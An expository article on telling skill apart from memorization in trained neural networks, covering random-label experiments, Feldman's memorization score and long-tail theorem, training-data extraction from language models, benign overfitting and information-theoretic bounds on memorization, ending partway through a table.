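# Telling skill apart from memorization inside trained neural networks

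## What does it mean for a network to memorize, and what does it mean for it to learn a skill?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. An automatic process called training sets the weights from examples. A trained network can give a right answer because its weights store that particular answer, which is memorization, or because they store a way to work out such answers, which is a skill or *procedure*. The difference matters for privacy and copyright, since a network that stores its examples can leak them. It also matters to anyone who wants to remove a piece of dangerous knowledge from a network and leave the rest working.

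A user might ask a chatbot for a famous poem word for word, the capital of France, the sum of 47 and 36, or the solution to a logic puzzle whose rules the user has just typed in. The correct answers are all just text, but the processes that produce them inside the network may have little in common. Nobody can derive the next line of a poem from general principles, so the poem must come from something like a stored copy. The fact that Paris is the capital of France must also be stored, but not necessarily as a particular sentence. If the puzzle really is new, the network can't have stored its solution.

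The sum is the awkward case because there are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, few enough for a network to store in a table. The network could answer 83 by looking up the sum, or by adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. An observer who sees only "83" can't tell which method it used. Evidence of the method has to come from the network's answers to other sums, from what it would have answered had this sum been missing from its training data, or from its weights.

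### How training works

A network that sorts photographs, for example, is trained on a *training set* of photographs with labels such as "cat" or "truck". For each photograph, it outputs a probability for every possible label. A formula called the *loss* combines the network's errors into one number, which is large when the right labels get low probabilities. *Gradient descent* lowers that number in steps. At each step, the computer calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of steps, the network usually gets most of the training set right.

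The aim of training a network is *generalization*, good performance on examples it did not train on. Engineers estimate generalization with a *test set* of examples that they hold back from training. The *generalization gap* is accuracy on the training set minus accuracy on the test set.

Language models are trained in the same way, but on text. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Gradient descent raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. *Attention* layers move information between positions, so that in "The capital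 of France is" the list for "is" can include information from "France". *MLP* layers (short for multilayer perceptron) transform the list at each position separately. Gradient descent writes both stored text and computation into the same weights, because the design doesn't reserve a separate place for each.

### A network can fit pure noise

A network can get its whole training set right without learning anything about the subject. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, keeping the network and training settings the same. The label on one photograph now carried no information about the label on any other, so there was no pattern to learn.

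A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100 percent accuracy on a training set with random labels, but scored 9.78 percent on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes gives. When trained on the true labels, the same network reached 100 percent on the training set and 85.75 percent on the test set. On ImageNet, a collection of a million images in a thousand categories, a larger network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor, and networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

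So a network with perfect training accuracy may have learned to recognise cats or may have learned a meaningless list. The result was also a problem for a good deal of theory. A classical way to guarantee generalization is to show that a family of models is too limited to fit random labels, but these networks can fit them, so the method gives no guarantee here.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that the experiment shows that architecture alone cannot explain why deep networks generalize, not that they cannot generalize. Networks can also learn something useful from training on random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained first on random labels and then on new photographs with real ones, and under some conditions the first stage helped. The weights had picked up something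 about photographs even though the labels contained no information about them. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, their networks fitted all of them, and test accuracy declined gradually as the share of random labels rose, so one network could evidently store both a usable pattern and a set of arbitrary exceptions.

### The memorization score

The random-label experiment compares whole networks. For a verdict on a single example, most researchers start from a definition by Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Call the training set $S$, the training algorithm $A$ and the resulting network $h$. Example number $i$ consists of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without it. The *memorization score* of the example is

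$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

These are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights. One can imagine training many networks with the example and many without it.

Suppose the training set contains an ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat". 98 percent of the networks that trained on it give that label, and so do 97 percent of the networks that didn't, because the other cats in the training set were enough. The score is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. Suppose another photograph of a cat is mislabelled "truck". 95 percent of the networks that trained on it answer "truck", compared with 5 percent of the others. An answer counts as correct if it matches the label, even when the label is wrong, so the score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Nothing else in the training set would lead a network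 to that answer, so the network must have stored it. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5.

The average memorization score over the training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. The left-hand probability averages to the expected training accuracy. The right-hand probability averages to the expected test accuracy, because the network on that side was trained without example $i$. (Strictly, this is the test accuracy of a network trained on one fewer example, which hardly matters in a large dataset.) The CIFAR-10 results therefore give an average score of roughly 0.90 for the network with random labels and 0.14 for the one with true labels. These averages don't show how the scores are spread. With true labels, most photographs could score near zero and a minority near one.

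Memorization in this sense is easy to confuse with overfitting, the stage of training at which performance on unseen data starts to get worse. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) distinguish the two in *SoK*, a review of the field, partly because memorization usually starts before overfitting. They also call the usual opposition between memorization and generalization somewhat artificial, because nobody can say exactly what separates a general pattern from a stored example.

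A more practical difficulty is that a low score is poor evidence of skill, even though a high score is good evidence of storage. If the training set contains two copies of the mislabelled cat, removing one leaves the other to teach the network to answer "truck". Both copies therefore score near zero, although the network has stored the wrong answer just as it did with one copy.

### Getting the text back out

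The vocabulary is messier for language models. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven main definitions of memorization and notes that one of them, "exact memorization", only counts how often the model's top guess for the next token is right. This measures accuracy, so it can't distinguish memorization from skill.

The most widely used tests look for *verbatim memorization*, the word-for-word reproduction of a training passage. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a training passage *extractable* if the model, given the beginning (the prefix), produces the rest (the suffix) exactly. The model always picks the most probable next token. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the text is extractable if the model completes "My phone number is" with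 that number. The suffixes in the experiments were fifty tokens long, about 25 words.

The experiment used the GPT-Neo models, whose training data are public. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Passages were also more extractable when the training data contained more copies of them or when the prefix was longer. For the largest model, the share rose from 33 percent with a 50-token prefix to 65 percent with a 450-token prefix. These shares come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text, so they don't describe the training data as a whole.

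A model can also produce an exact match by guessing well. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset, and it completed about 6 percent of them correctly, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) make this kind of check a requirement. They count an exact match as evidence of memorization only if the model reproduces comparable unseen text much less often. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. With ten-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization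 was just predictable text. With fifty-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent came from a single passage whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

The test can also miss memorized text. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author and found that Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5 percent of the older book a higher probability than any comparable stretch of the later one. Yet the model would produce only 12.3 percent of the older book word for word within 100,000 attempts. A model can hold a good deal of text that it will almost never reproduce, so its failure to produce a text doesn't prove that the text is gone.

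### Where the tests disagree

Feldman's score can be applied to language models by replacing the probability of a right label with accuracy on the tokens of a document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) call the result *counterfactual memorization* in their paper *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. Training new models for every document would take far too much compute, so they trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and used the same models to score every document. Any given document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from that of the other 300.

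In a collection of news articles, an odd all-caps text about employment discrimination scored 0.65, a report on a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, and a formulaic notice about new stock options, one of many with the same wording, scored 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), whereas extraction rises with the number of copies.

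The two measures can give opposite results for the same text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 can recite the whole of the MIT licence, a standard text that programmers attach to their code. By the extraction measure, this is about the clearest case of memorization there is. But licences like it occur thousands of times in the training data, so the model would lose nothing if one copy were removed. The counterfactual score of each copy must therefore be close to zero, which means the licence doesn't count as memorized by that measure.

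Conversely, a document can have a high counterfactual score but fail the extraction test. If a model gets 85 percent of a document's tokens right and the errors fall at random, the chance of fifty correct tokens in a row is about 0.03 percent.

I would be a mistake to pick a winner here, because the measures answer different questions. Extraction shows whether a text comes back out of the model. The counterfactual score shows whether one particular document put it there, which is what the writer of that document may care about. (Other researchers measure in bits how much information a model holds about its training examples.)

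Tests that need less compute than the counterfactual test have the same ambiguity. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its average probability after randomly drawn prefixes. A model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", but that name is also likely in many other places. By this criterion, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that earlier tests would label memorized are just common text. This correction is useful for judging whether a model might leak a specific passage, but it doesn't show that the model worked out "John Doe", because the model had to store common phrases too.

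### From recitation to procedure

A model can reproduce text exactly through more than one process. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng et al., 2024) sorts the passages that the Pythia language models could reproduce into three categories. Most were *recitation*, defined as text with at least six copies in the training data, such as licences, liturgy and web page boilerplate. Some were *reconstruction* of a predictable pattern, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that has learned the pattern can continue it without having seen that sequence, so a small procedure can produce what looks like verbatim memorization. The rest were *recollection*, rarer text that follows no simple template. Its share grew from 4.49 percent in the smallest model to 11.34 percent in the largest.

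*Fact recall* is less closely tied to the text. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France uses a specific piece of stored information, but no particular wording. Zhang and colleagues designed the counterfactual score to ignore common knowledge of this sort, and give "Paris is a city in France" as an example. We should therefore expect near-zero scores for the best-known facts a model has stored.

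So fresh wording doesn't show that a model worked something out, whether it is writing prose or computer code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave models the opening of a function from their training data and let them write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs and compared their behaviour. For 0.3 to 3.4 percent of the functions, the model's version behaved like the original despite substantially different text, and an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, could not match the behaviour. In one case the model reproduced arbitrary rules that a programmer had written into the original, but the code was so completely restructured that comparing the texts would not have revealed the memorization.

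Unlike a table of memorized answers, a procedure works on many inputs, including ones absent from training. A table of the 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers has no entry for 4,712 + 3,655, but adding digit by digit and carrying still gives the right answer. The procedure itself relies on facts such as 7 + 6 = 13, which the network must either store or get some other way. So a single calculation may use skill at some steps and memory at others.

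A correct answer to the logic puzzle may also come from memory. Popular puzzles circulate online with their solutions, and a model that has stored a solution can produce flawless reasoning without working through the puzzle. This approach fails if someone changes a rule so that the stored solution is no longer correct.

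## Why would good generalization require memorizing rare examples?

The CIFAR-10 network trained on true labels got every training photograph right and about 14 percent of new ones wrong, so it must have memorized many labels. Feldman, in the paper that introduced the memorization score, argues that for many datasets, an algorithm that ignores oddities in the data will make more mistakes on new examples. This contradicts traditional statistical advice, which treats such memorization as a fault because real datasets contain mistakes and oddities, and an algorithm that fits all of them should predict worse than one that sticks to the general pattern.

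### One example of its kind

Photographs labelled "bird" include many subpopulations, such as different species, close-ups, birds in the sky, and birds half hidden by leaves. Feldman assumes that the data has a *long tail*, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data. Object counts in SUN, a collection of annotated scenes, fit this pattern, as do classification tasks with more than 10,000 fine-grained labels.

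He also assumes that the learning algorithm has no advance information about how frequent any particular kind is, and that it can't reliably label a kind until it has been given at least one example.

A training set of such data will contain many *singletons*, each the only example of its kind. Whether a singleton's label is worth storing depends on how often its kind will turn up again. Suppose the training set has $n$ examples. If the kind has a frequency near $1/n$, about one in every $n$ future examples will belong to it, so storing the label can lower the error rate by about $1/n$. That gain is tiny, but a long tail contains thousands of such kinds. If the frequency is far below $1/n$, the label is practically useless, but a single example is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

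One of Feldman's illustrations can be worked out for a training set of 1,000 examples. Half of all data comes from 500 kinds with a frequency of one in a thousand each, and the other half comes from 500,000 kinds with a frequency of one in a million each. On average, the training set will contain about 184 singletons (examples that are the only one of their kind) from the more common kinds and 500 from the rarer ones. The kinds behind the 184 make up 18 percent of future data, and those behind the 500 make up 0.05 percent. An algorithm given the frequency of each kind could skip the 500 and lose almost nothing. Without the frequencies, it has no way to distinguish the two groups, and each of the 684 singletons it skips has a 27 percent chance of being a useful one from the more common kinds.

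### The theorem

Feldman's basic model treats each of $N$ kinds as a single point with a single label. Each kind gets its frequency by an independent random draw from a list of possible frequencies, and the frequencies are then scaled to add up to one. The labels come from a separate probability distribution, which represents whatever the algorithm could know about them beforehand. For any learning algorithm $A$,

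$$\operatorname{err}(A)\;\ge\;\operatorname{opt}\;+\;\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ does not fit}].$$

Here $\operatorname{err}(A)$ is the expected error on new data, and $\operatorname{opt}$ is the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve from the same information. It can be well above zero, since nobody can reliably label kinds that are missing from the training set. The price of each unfitted singleton is

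$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_\alpha\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. A kind with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ examples with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. So $\tau_1$ is an average of the frequencies in which each kind counts in proportion to its chance of being a singleton. Put more simply, it is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it has turned up exactly once. In the example with 684 singletons, it comes to about 0.00027, roughly a quarter of $1/n$.

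The proof depends on frequencies and labels being independent. The labels in the training set carry no information about which singletons belong to the more common kinds, so an algorithm can't use them to choose which singletons to get wrong. Each singleton it gets wrong adds $\tau_1$ to its generalization error on average, whichever one it is. (The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.) The best strategy in this model is to fit every example, and an algorithm can do that without knowing the list of frequencies.

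Feldman calculates how much error results from not memorizing rare examples under a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, the most common kind appears about 4,400 times on average, the 4,400th about once, and the rarest 0.09 times. About 17 percent of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons, and $\tau_1$, the expected frequency of a kind seen once, is about $0.47/n$. Failing to fit an average singleton therefore adds about five times as much expected error as failing to fit one from the rarest kind.

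Getting all 8,500 wrong would add 8,500 × 0.47 / 50,000, or 8 percentage points, to the error. If there are ten equally common classes, guessing gets a tenth of them right, which leaves about 7 points. The lowest achievable error is about 15 percent, because some 17 percent of new examples belong to kinds with no training example, and even the best algorithm gets nine in ten of those wrong. Refusing to fit singletons would therefore raise the error from about 15 to about 22 percent.

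Fitting an example isn't the same as memorizing it, but an algorithm can fit an unpredictable label only by storing it, which gives the example a high memorization score.

Standard theory leads to the opposite advice because its guarantees are upper limits on the error. A limit that ignores how often each kind of example occurs must hold even when every singleton comes from a kind too rare to matter. Fitting singletons gains nothing in that case, so such a limit can never justify fitting them.

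### Photographs don't repeat

The basic model lets the same point occur in both training and test data, which makes little sense for photographs because they almost never recur pixel for pixel. One could alter any image classifier to give wrong answers on all its training photographs without changing its other answers. Its training accuracy would fall to zero, but its test accuracy would stay the same. Fitting a training photograph therefore matters for test accuracy only if it affects the answers to other photographs of the same kind.

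Feldman calls this link *coupling*. For a kind with one training example, it relates the algorithm's distribution of answers on that example to its distribution on a random new member of the kind. If the two distributions' probabilities for every set of answers differ by at most $1-\lambda_1$, each unfitted singleton adds at least $\lambda_1\tau_1$ to the generalization error. The original theorem applies in full when $\lambda_1$ is 1, because the two distributions are then identical, and the bound falls to zero when $\lambda_1$ is 0.

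A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has full coupling if every kind forms a tight cluster far from the others. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers when the kinds point in nearly unrelated directions. In his example, on the order of $n^2$ dimensions are enough to guarantee this for $n$ training examples. For 50,000 examples that would be 2.5 billion dimensions, far more than a small photograph has, although fewer may be enough in practice. For deep networks, he offers only the analogy that their last layers behave somewhat like nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much a real network gains from storing one odd photograph, which can only be determined by experiment.

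### Wrong labels

Some singletons are mislabelled, and an algorithm often cannot tell which. Usynin and colleagues describe mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable, during training, from useful examples of rare kinds. Feldman argues that a label is still worth fitting if it is more likely to be right than any alternative. The margin $\kappa$ is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. Each unfitted singleton then adds $\kappa\tau_1$ to the expected error instead of $\tau_1$.

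Suppose someone replaces 20 percent of the labels with random ones from ten classes. A singleton's label is still correct with probability 0.82, since a random replacement is sometimes right, and each of the other nine labels has a probability of 0.02. The margin is 0.8, so the algorithm should fit all the singletons, even though 18 percent of the stored labels will be wrong.

Memorizing rare examples can help a network generalize, but memorizing a mislabelled example of a common kind can hurt. If a thousand similar photographs are labelled "cat" and one is labelled "truck", the "truck" label is almost certainly wrong, and a network that fits it may misclassify similar photographs of cats. Feldman argues that memorization is still worthwhile on standard benchmarks because they contain few wrong labels, and those are mostly on unusual examples.

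Memorization does harm when ordinary examples have wrong labels. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, flipped a share of the training labels at random, and trained networks until they fitted every label. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. The paper calls this *tempered* overfitting. In *benign* overfitting, the error approaches the best achievable, and in *catastrophic* overfitting, the network does no better than guessing. Networks were benign when training stopped early, before they had fitted the noise.

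This is consistent with Feldman, because random flips mostly affect examples of common kinds, where the other examples already show the right answer. The harm may also depend on the number of input dimensions. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves, for a simple family of networks, that overfitting gradually changes from tempered to benign as that number grows.

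### If rare cases follow from common ones

Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) point out in *Memorize to Generalize* that Feldman's result assumes the labels of different kinds of examples are essentially independent, so examples of one kind reveal little about the label of another. This is often false, since a network that has never seen a particular rare breed of dog may still recognise its fur, snout and four legs.

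In such a case the network should still get the singleton right, but it doesn't need to memorize it. In Feldman's formulas, if the other examples are enough to predict a label with 90 percent confidence, memorization can add only the remaining 10 percent, and the bound doesn't imply any added error from limiting the memorization score to 0.1. The theorem therefore doesn't set a fixed amount of memorization that every algorithm needs on a given dataset. Feldman notes that kinds depend on how the algorithm represents its inputs and needn't match human categories. An algorithm with a better representation may treat two kinds as one, which leaves it fewer singletons to memorize.

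However, a rule removes the need to memorize only if the learning algorithm can find it. Cryptographers can write short programs whose outputs look random to any practical algorithm. If such a program generated the labels, a network would still have to memorize them one by one. So whether memorization is necessary depends on the algorithm's ability to find patterns.

An algorithm that handles unseen cases may still rely on memorized rare examples. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters from other alphabets. Each of these characters had an arbitrary value from 0 to 9 and appeared in exactly one training example. The test examples combined two of these characters, which never appeared together in training.

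A network that processed the three images separately and added up the results had a test loss of 0.18. Training it with strong weight decay, which pushes the weights towards zero and discourages memorization, raised the test loss to 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer fitted the training data well, but its test loss was about 23 with or without weight decay, because its design did not let it combine the values it had stored.

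The test used the same ten character images as the training set, so it shows that networks can recombine stored items, not that they can recognise new members of a rare kind. Strong weight decay also affects much more than memorization, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing memorization. Still, it shows how Feldman's assumption about unseen kinds can fail for whole examples but hold for their parts. A network can compute the sum of two rare characters without having stored that sum, but it does need to have stored each character's arbitrary value.

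### If the tail has a gap, or the data outnumber the kinds

The error added by skipping singletons depends on kinds with frequencies near $1/n$, and a dataset can have many singletons without any such kinds. For example, half the data in a training set of 50,000 examples could come from kinds common enough to appear at least 26 times on average, and the other half from kinds with frequencies below one in 5 billion. Nearly half the training set would be singletons, but Feldman shows that skipping all of them would add at most $1/n$, or 0.002 percentage points, to the error, so the traditional advice would be fine in this case.

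A Zipf distribution has no such gap. As the training set grows, $1/n$ falls and rarer kinds of examples become worth learning, until even the rarest kind appears many times. Feldman calculates what happens before that point for ten classes and an algorithm whose memorization scores can't exceed 0.5.

| Kinds | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from the limit on memorization |
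|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |

Memorization still matters with ten training examples per kind. In the last row, only about 2 percent of the examples are singletons, but limiting memorization nearly doubles the error. With 500,000 examples of the same 5,000 kinds, the training set would contain less than one singleton on average, and the argument would no longer apply.

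An experiment by Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, partly supports this. They gave every training image an arbitrary extra label and trained a second output layer to predict these labels, which is possible only if the network's internal representation still identifies individual images. They then trained the rest of the network to make that layer fail. On a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few examples, the network could no longer recognise the rare classes. Test accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. The method didn't help on smaller portions of ImageNet, but on the full collection of 1.28 million images it raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5 percent.

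The pattern is what we would expect from Feldman's argument, but the gain on ImageNet is hard to interpret. The pressure applied only to the network's final layer, and memorization increased in some earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorization in all twelve layers, the gain in accuracy disappeared. The improvement may therefore depend on where the network memorized as well as how much.

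### Harmless and necessary are different claims

Separate theoretical work examines why fitting noise often does little damage. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studies a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. With more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, including the noise. The paper analyzes the setting with the smallest weights overall. Its predictions are close to optimal only if the number of directions in which the inputs hardly vary is considerably larger than the number of examples. The noise in the labels then spreads over these directions, where it has little effect on new predictions.

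Benign overfitting depends on fairly delicate conditions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) finds that it generally fails in linear regression when the true relationship isn't linear. Even where it occurs, it shows only that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well. Feldman points out that for the problems in this literature, some other algorithm predicts equally well or better without fitting the data perfectly, so benign overfitting can't explain why an algorithm would need to memorize.

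Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi showed that good prediction can require memorization in linear regression too, even without rare kinds of examples. They measure memorization by training error. If the noise in the labels has variance $\sigma^2$, an algorithm that recovered the true relationship exactly would have a training error of about $\sigma^2$, because it would leave the noise unexplained. They proved that when the noise is small, near-optimal prediction requires a much lower training error, on the order of $\sigma^4$, so the best algorithm has to fit most of the noise.

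Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, extend this to nearly any prior, meaning the probability distribution that describes what is known about the true weights before training. Two numbers determine the answer. The variance $V$ is the average squared size of the true signal on the training inputs. The Fisher information $J$ measures how sharply the prior's density for that signal changes from place to place, so that $1/J$ is small when the prior is concentrated around particular values. The training error of the best possible estimator satisfies

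$$\frac{\sigma^4}{V+\sigma^2}\;\le\;\text{training error}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^4}{1/J+\sigma^2}.$$

Any estimator with a very different training error must predict worse. When $\sigma^2$ is below $1/J$, the estimator's training error must be below $J\sigma^4$, which means a near-perfect fit when the noise is very small. When $\sigma^2$ is above $V$, a training error below $\sigma^2-V$ is a sign of harmful overfitting.

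One example is a problem with twice as many weights as examples and a bell-curve prior that favours no direction, scaled so that $V$ is 1 and $1/J$ is 0.5. The best estimator leaves only 1 to 2 percent of the noise variance unfitted when that variance is 0.01, but 80 to 89 percent when it is 4. The reasoning resembles Feldman's treatment of wrong labels. When noise is small, a surprising observation probably reflects something real about the signal, so the algorithm should fit it, whereas with large noise the surprise is probably just noise.

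Between $1/J$ and $V$, the best share of noise to leave unfitted can rise and fall as the noise increases. The results cover only linear models, and a low training error isn't the same as a high memorization score. But they show how much the best estimator depends on the assumptions about the problem's structure built into the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm uses the fact that only a few directions matter, one for every ten training examples. With the same small noise variance of 0.01, the best estimator then leaves about 90 percent of the noise unfitted, compared with 1 to 2 percent without that information.

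## Must an accurate model also store irrelevant details of its training data?

Feldman's long-tail theorem concerns labels. A label for one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits to store, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 24,576. But to apply a stored label to new photographs of the same kind, the network must also store something about the original photograph. A single example isn't enough to determine which of its details other photographs of that kind will share.

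Real models store details of little general use. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) cite an estimate that attackers could extract at least 0.85 percent of the training data of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, including personal addresses and web links. They ask whether such memorization is a fault of particular algorithms or necessary for any accurate algorithm.

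### Counting memorization in bits

The *mutual information* between a model $M$ and its training data $X$ is how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the data. It equals $I(M;X)=H(X)-H(X\mid M)$, where the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the data are 100 tosses of a fair coin. A model that stores every toss has 100 bits of information about them, one that stores only the first three tosses has 3 bits, and one that stores only the number of heads has about 4.4 bits.

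Some of a model's information about its data is what it was supposed to learn. If the coin might be biased, the number of heads is the best evidence of the bias. *Excess memorization* leaves this part out. Let $\theta$ be the source of the data, such as the bias of the coin or the features that define a species. For an algorithm $A$ that turns the training data $X$ into a model $A(X)$,

$$\operatorname{mem}(A)=I(A(X);X\mid\theta)=I(A(X);X)-I(A(X);\theta).$$

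Excess information is the information a model contains about its particular training examples beyond what it contains about their source. If we already know that the coin is fair, all 4.4 bits in the number of heads are excess, so even a harmless average contains a little excess information.

### A task that requires near-copies

*When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) presents a task in which an accurate model must store many irrelevant details of its training data. As Feldman and colleagues describe it, each example is a string of $d$ bits. Each kind of string has fixed values at a number of positions on the order of $\sqrt d$, and random values everywhere else. Many kinds appear only once in the training data. Brown and colleagues proved that with $n$ training examples, every accurate algorithm must store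 on the order of $nd$ bits of information about them. That is a constant fraction of the training set, and most of it is irrelevant to the task.

Suppose strings are 10,000 bits long, and strings of the same kind share the same bits at 500 fixed positions and are random elsewhere. An algorithm that has seen one example of a kind can't tell which positions are fixed, but it can store the whole string and count how many positions match a new one. An unrelated string matches at about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50. Another string of the same kind matches at all 500 fixed positions and about half of the rest, or about 5,250 in total. With a cut-off of 5,125 matches, the algorithm is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

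If it stores only 1,000 of the positions, the averages are 500 and 525 with a standard deviation of about 16, and the error rate rises to about 21 percent. Each position provides so little evidence that the algorithm needs nearly all of them. Of the 10,000 stored bits, 500 are information about the kind and 9,500 are excess.

The theorem covers every strategy, not just the one in this calculation. But it relies on an artificial task with strings of bits, and it counts only kinds with a single training example. Feldman and colleagues set out to remove both limitations.

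### How weak resemblance leads to a lower bound

The simplest task uses lists of $d$ real numbers. Each kind has a centre $\theta$, with every coordinate drawn at random from a bell curve. A member of the kind is $\lambda\theta$ plus random noise, where $\lambda$ is the correlation between a member and its centre. The algorithm gets $n$ members and must then decide whether a new point belongs to the same kind or is unrelated, where both are equally likely.

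The proof starts from the *data processing inequality*, which states that processing data cannot create information. The model gets information about a new member of the kind only through the training examples, so it can't have more information about the new member than about those examples. When the new member only weakly resembles the training examples, a *strong* data processing inequality holds. For every bit the model has about the training examples, it has at most $\rho$ bits about the new member, where $\rho$ is much less than 1.

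An accurate model must have some information about new members, since otherwise it couldn't distinguish them from unrelated points. For an error rate of $\alpha$, it needs at least $C_\alpha=(1-2\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ bits, and therefore at least $C_\alpha/\rho$ bits about the training examples. Part of this is legitimate information about the centre. A second strong inequality limits that part to a share $\tau$ of the total, and the rest is excess:

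$$\operatorname{mem}(A)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\tau}{\rho}\,C_\alpha .$$

For one training example, $\rho=\lambda^4$ and $\tau=\lambda^2$. Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Comparing new points with one stored example then gives an error rate of just under a third, compared with a half for guessing. An error rate of a third requires only a third of a bit about the new member. But $\rho$ is 1/10,000, so the model must store at least 3,333 bits about its training example, of which at least 3,300 are excess.

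The result depends heavily on how weakly members of the same kind resemble each other. Feldman and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on the order of $d^{-1/4}$ so that one example is just about enough to learn from. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same formula requires only 4 bits of excess. In a real network, the relevant correlation is between internal representations of two examples, not between the raw photographs or texts. A network that has learned to discard lighting and background when it represents a bird may need to store very little about a rare species. The theorem applies when a network has no such representation, or when even a good representation leaves members of the same kind only weakly correlated.

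### More examples, less about each one

With $n$ examples of a kind, the minimum for the bell-curve task falls to the order of $d/n$ bits. An algorithm can come close to this by averaging the examples, which cancels some of the noise, and storing only about $d/n$ coordinates of the average. Feldman and colleagues prove that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors when $n$ is below a small multiple of $\sqrt d$.

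In the task from Brown and colleagues, the minimum falls much faster, in proportion to $d/2^{2n}$. The algorithm can look for positions where all its examples agree. The fixed positions always agree, but each additional example halves the number of random positions that agree by chance, so the share of fixed positions among the candidates roughly doubles. The number of positions the algorithm must store is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so it falls to about a quarter. With 500 fixed positions and four examples, about 285 stored positions work as well as all 10,000 did with one example. (The algorithm must also record which positions these are, which adds a logarithmic factor.)

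The table gives the two rates for $d$ = 10,000, ignoring constants.

| Examples of the kind | Bell-curve task, $d/n$ | Task with fixed positions, $d/2^{2n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
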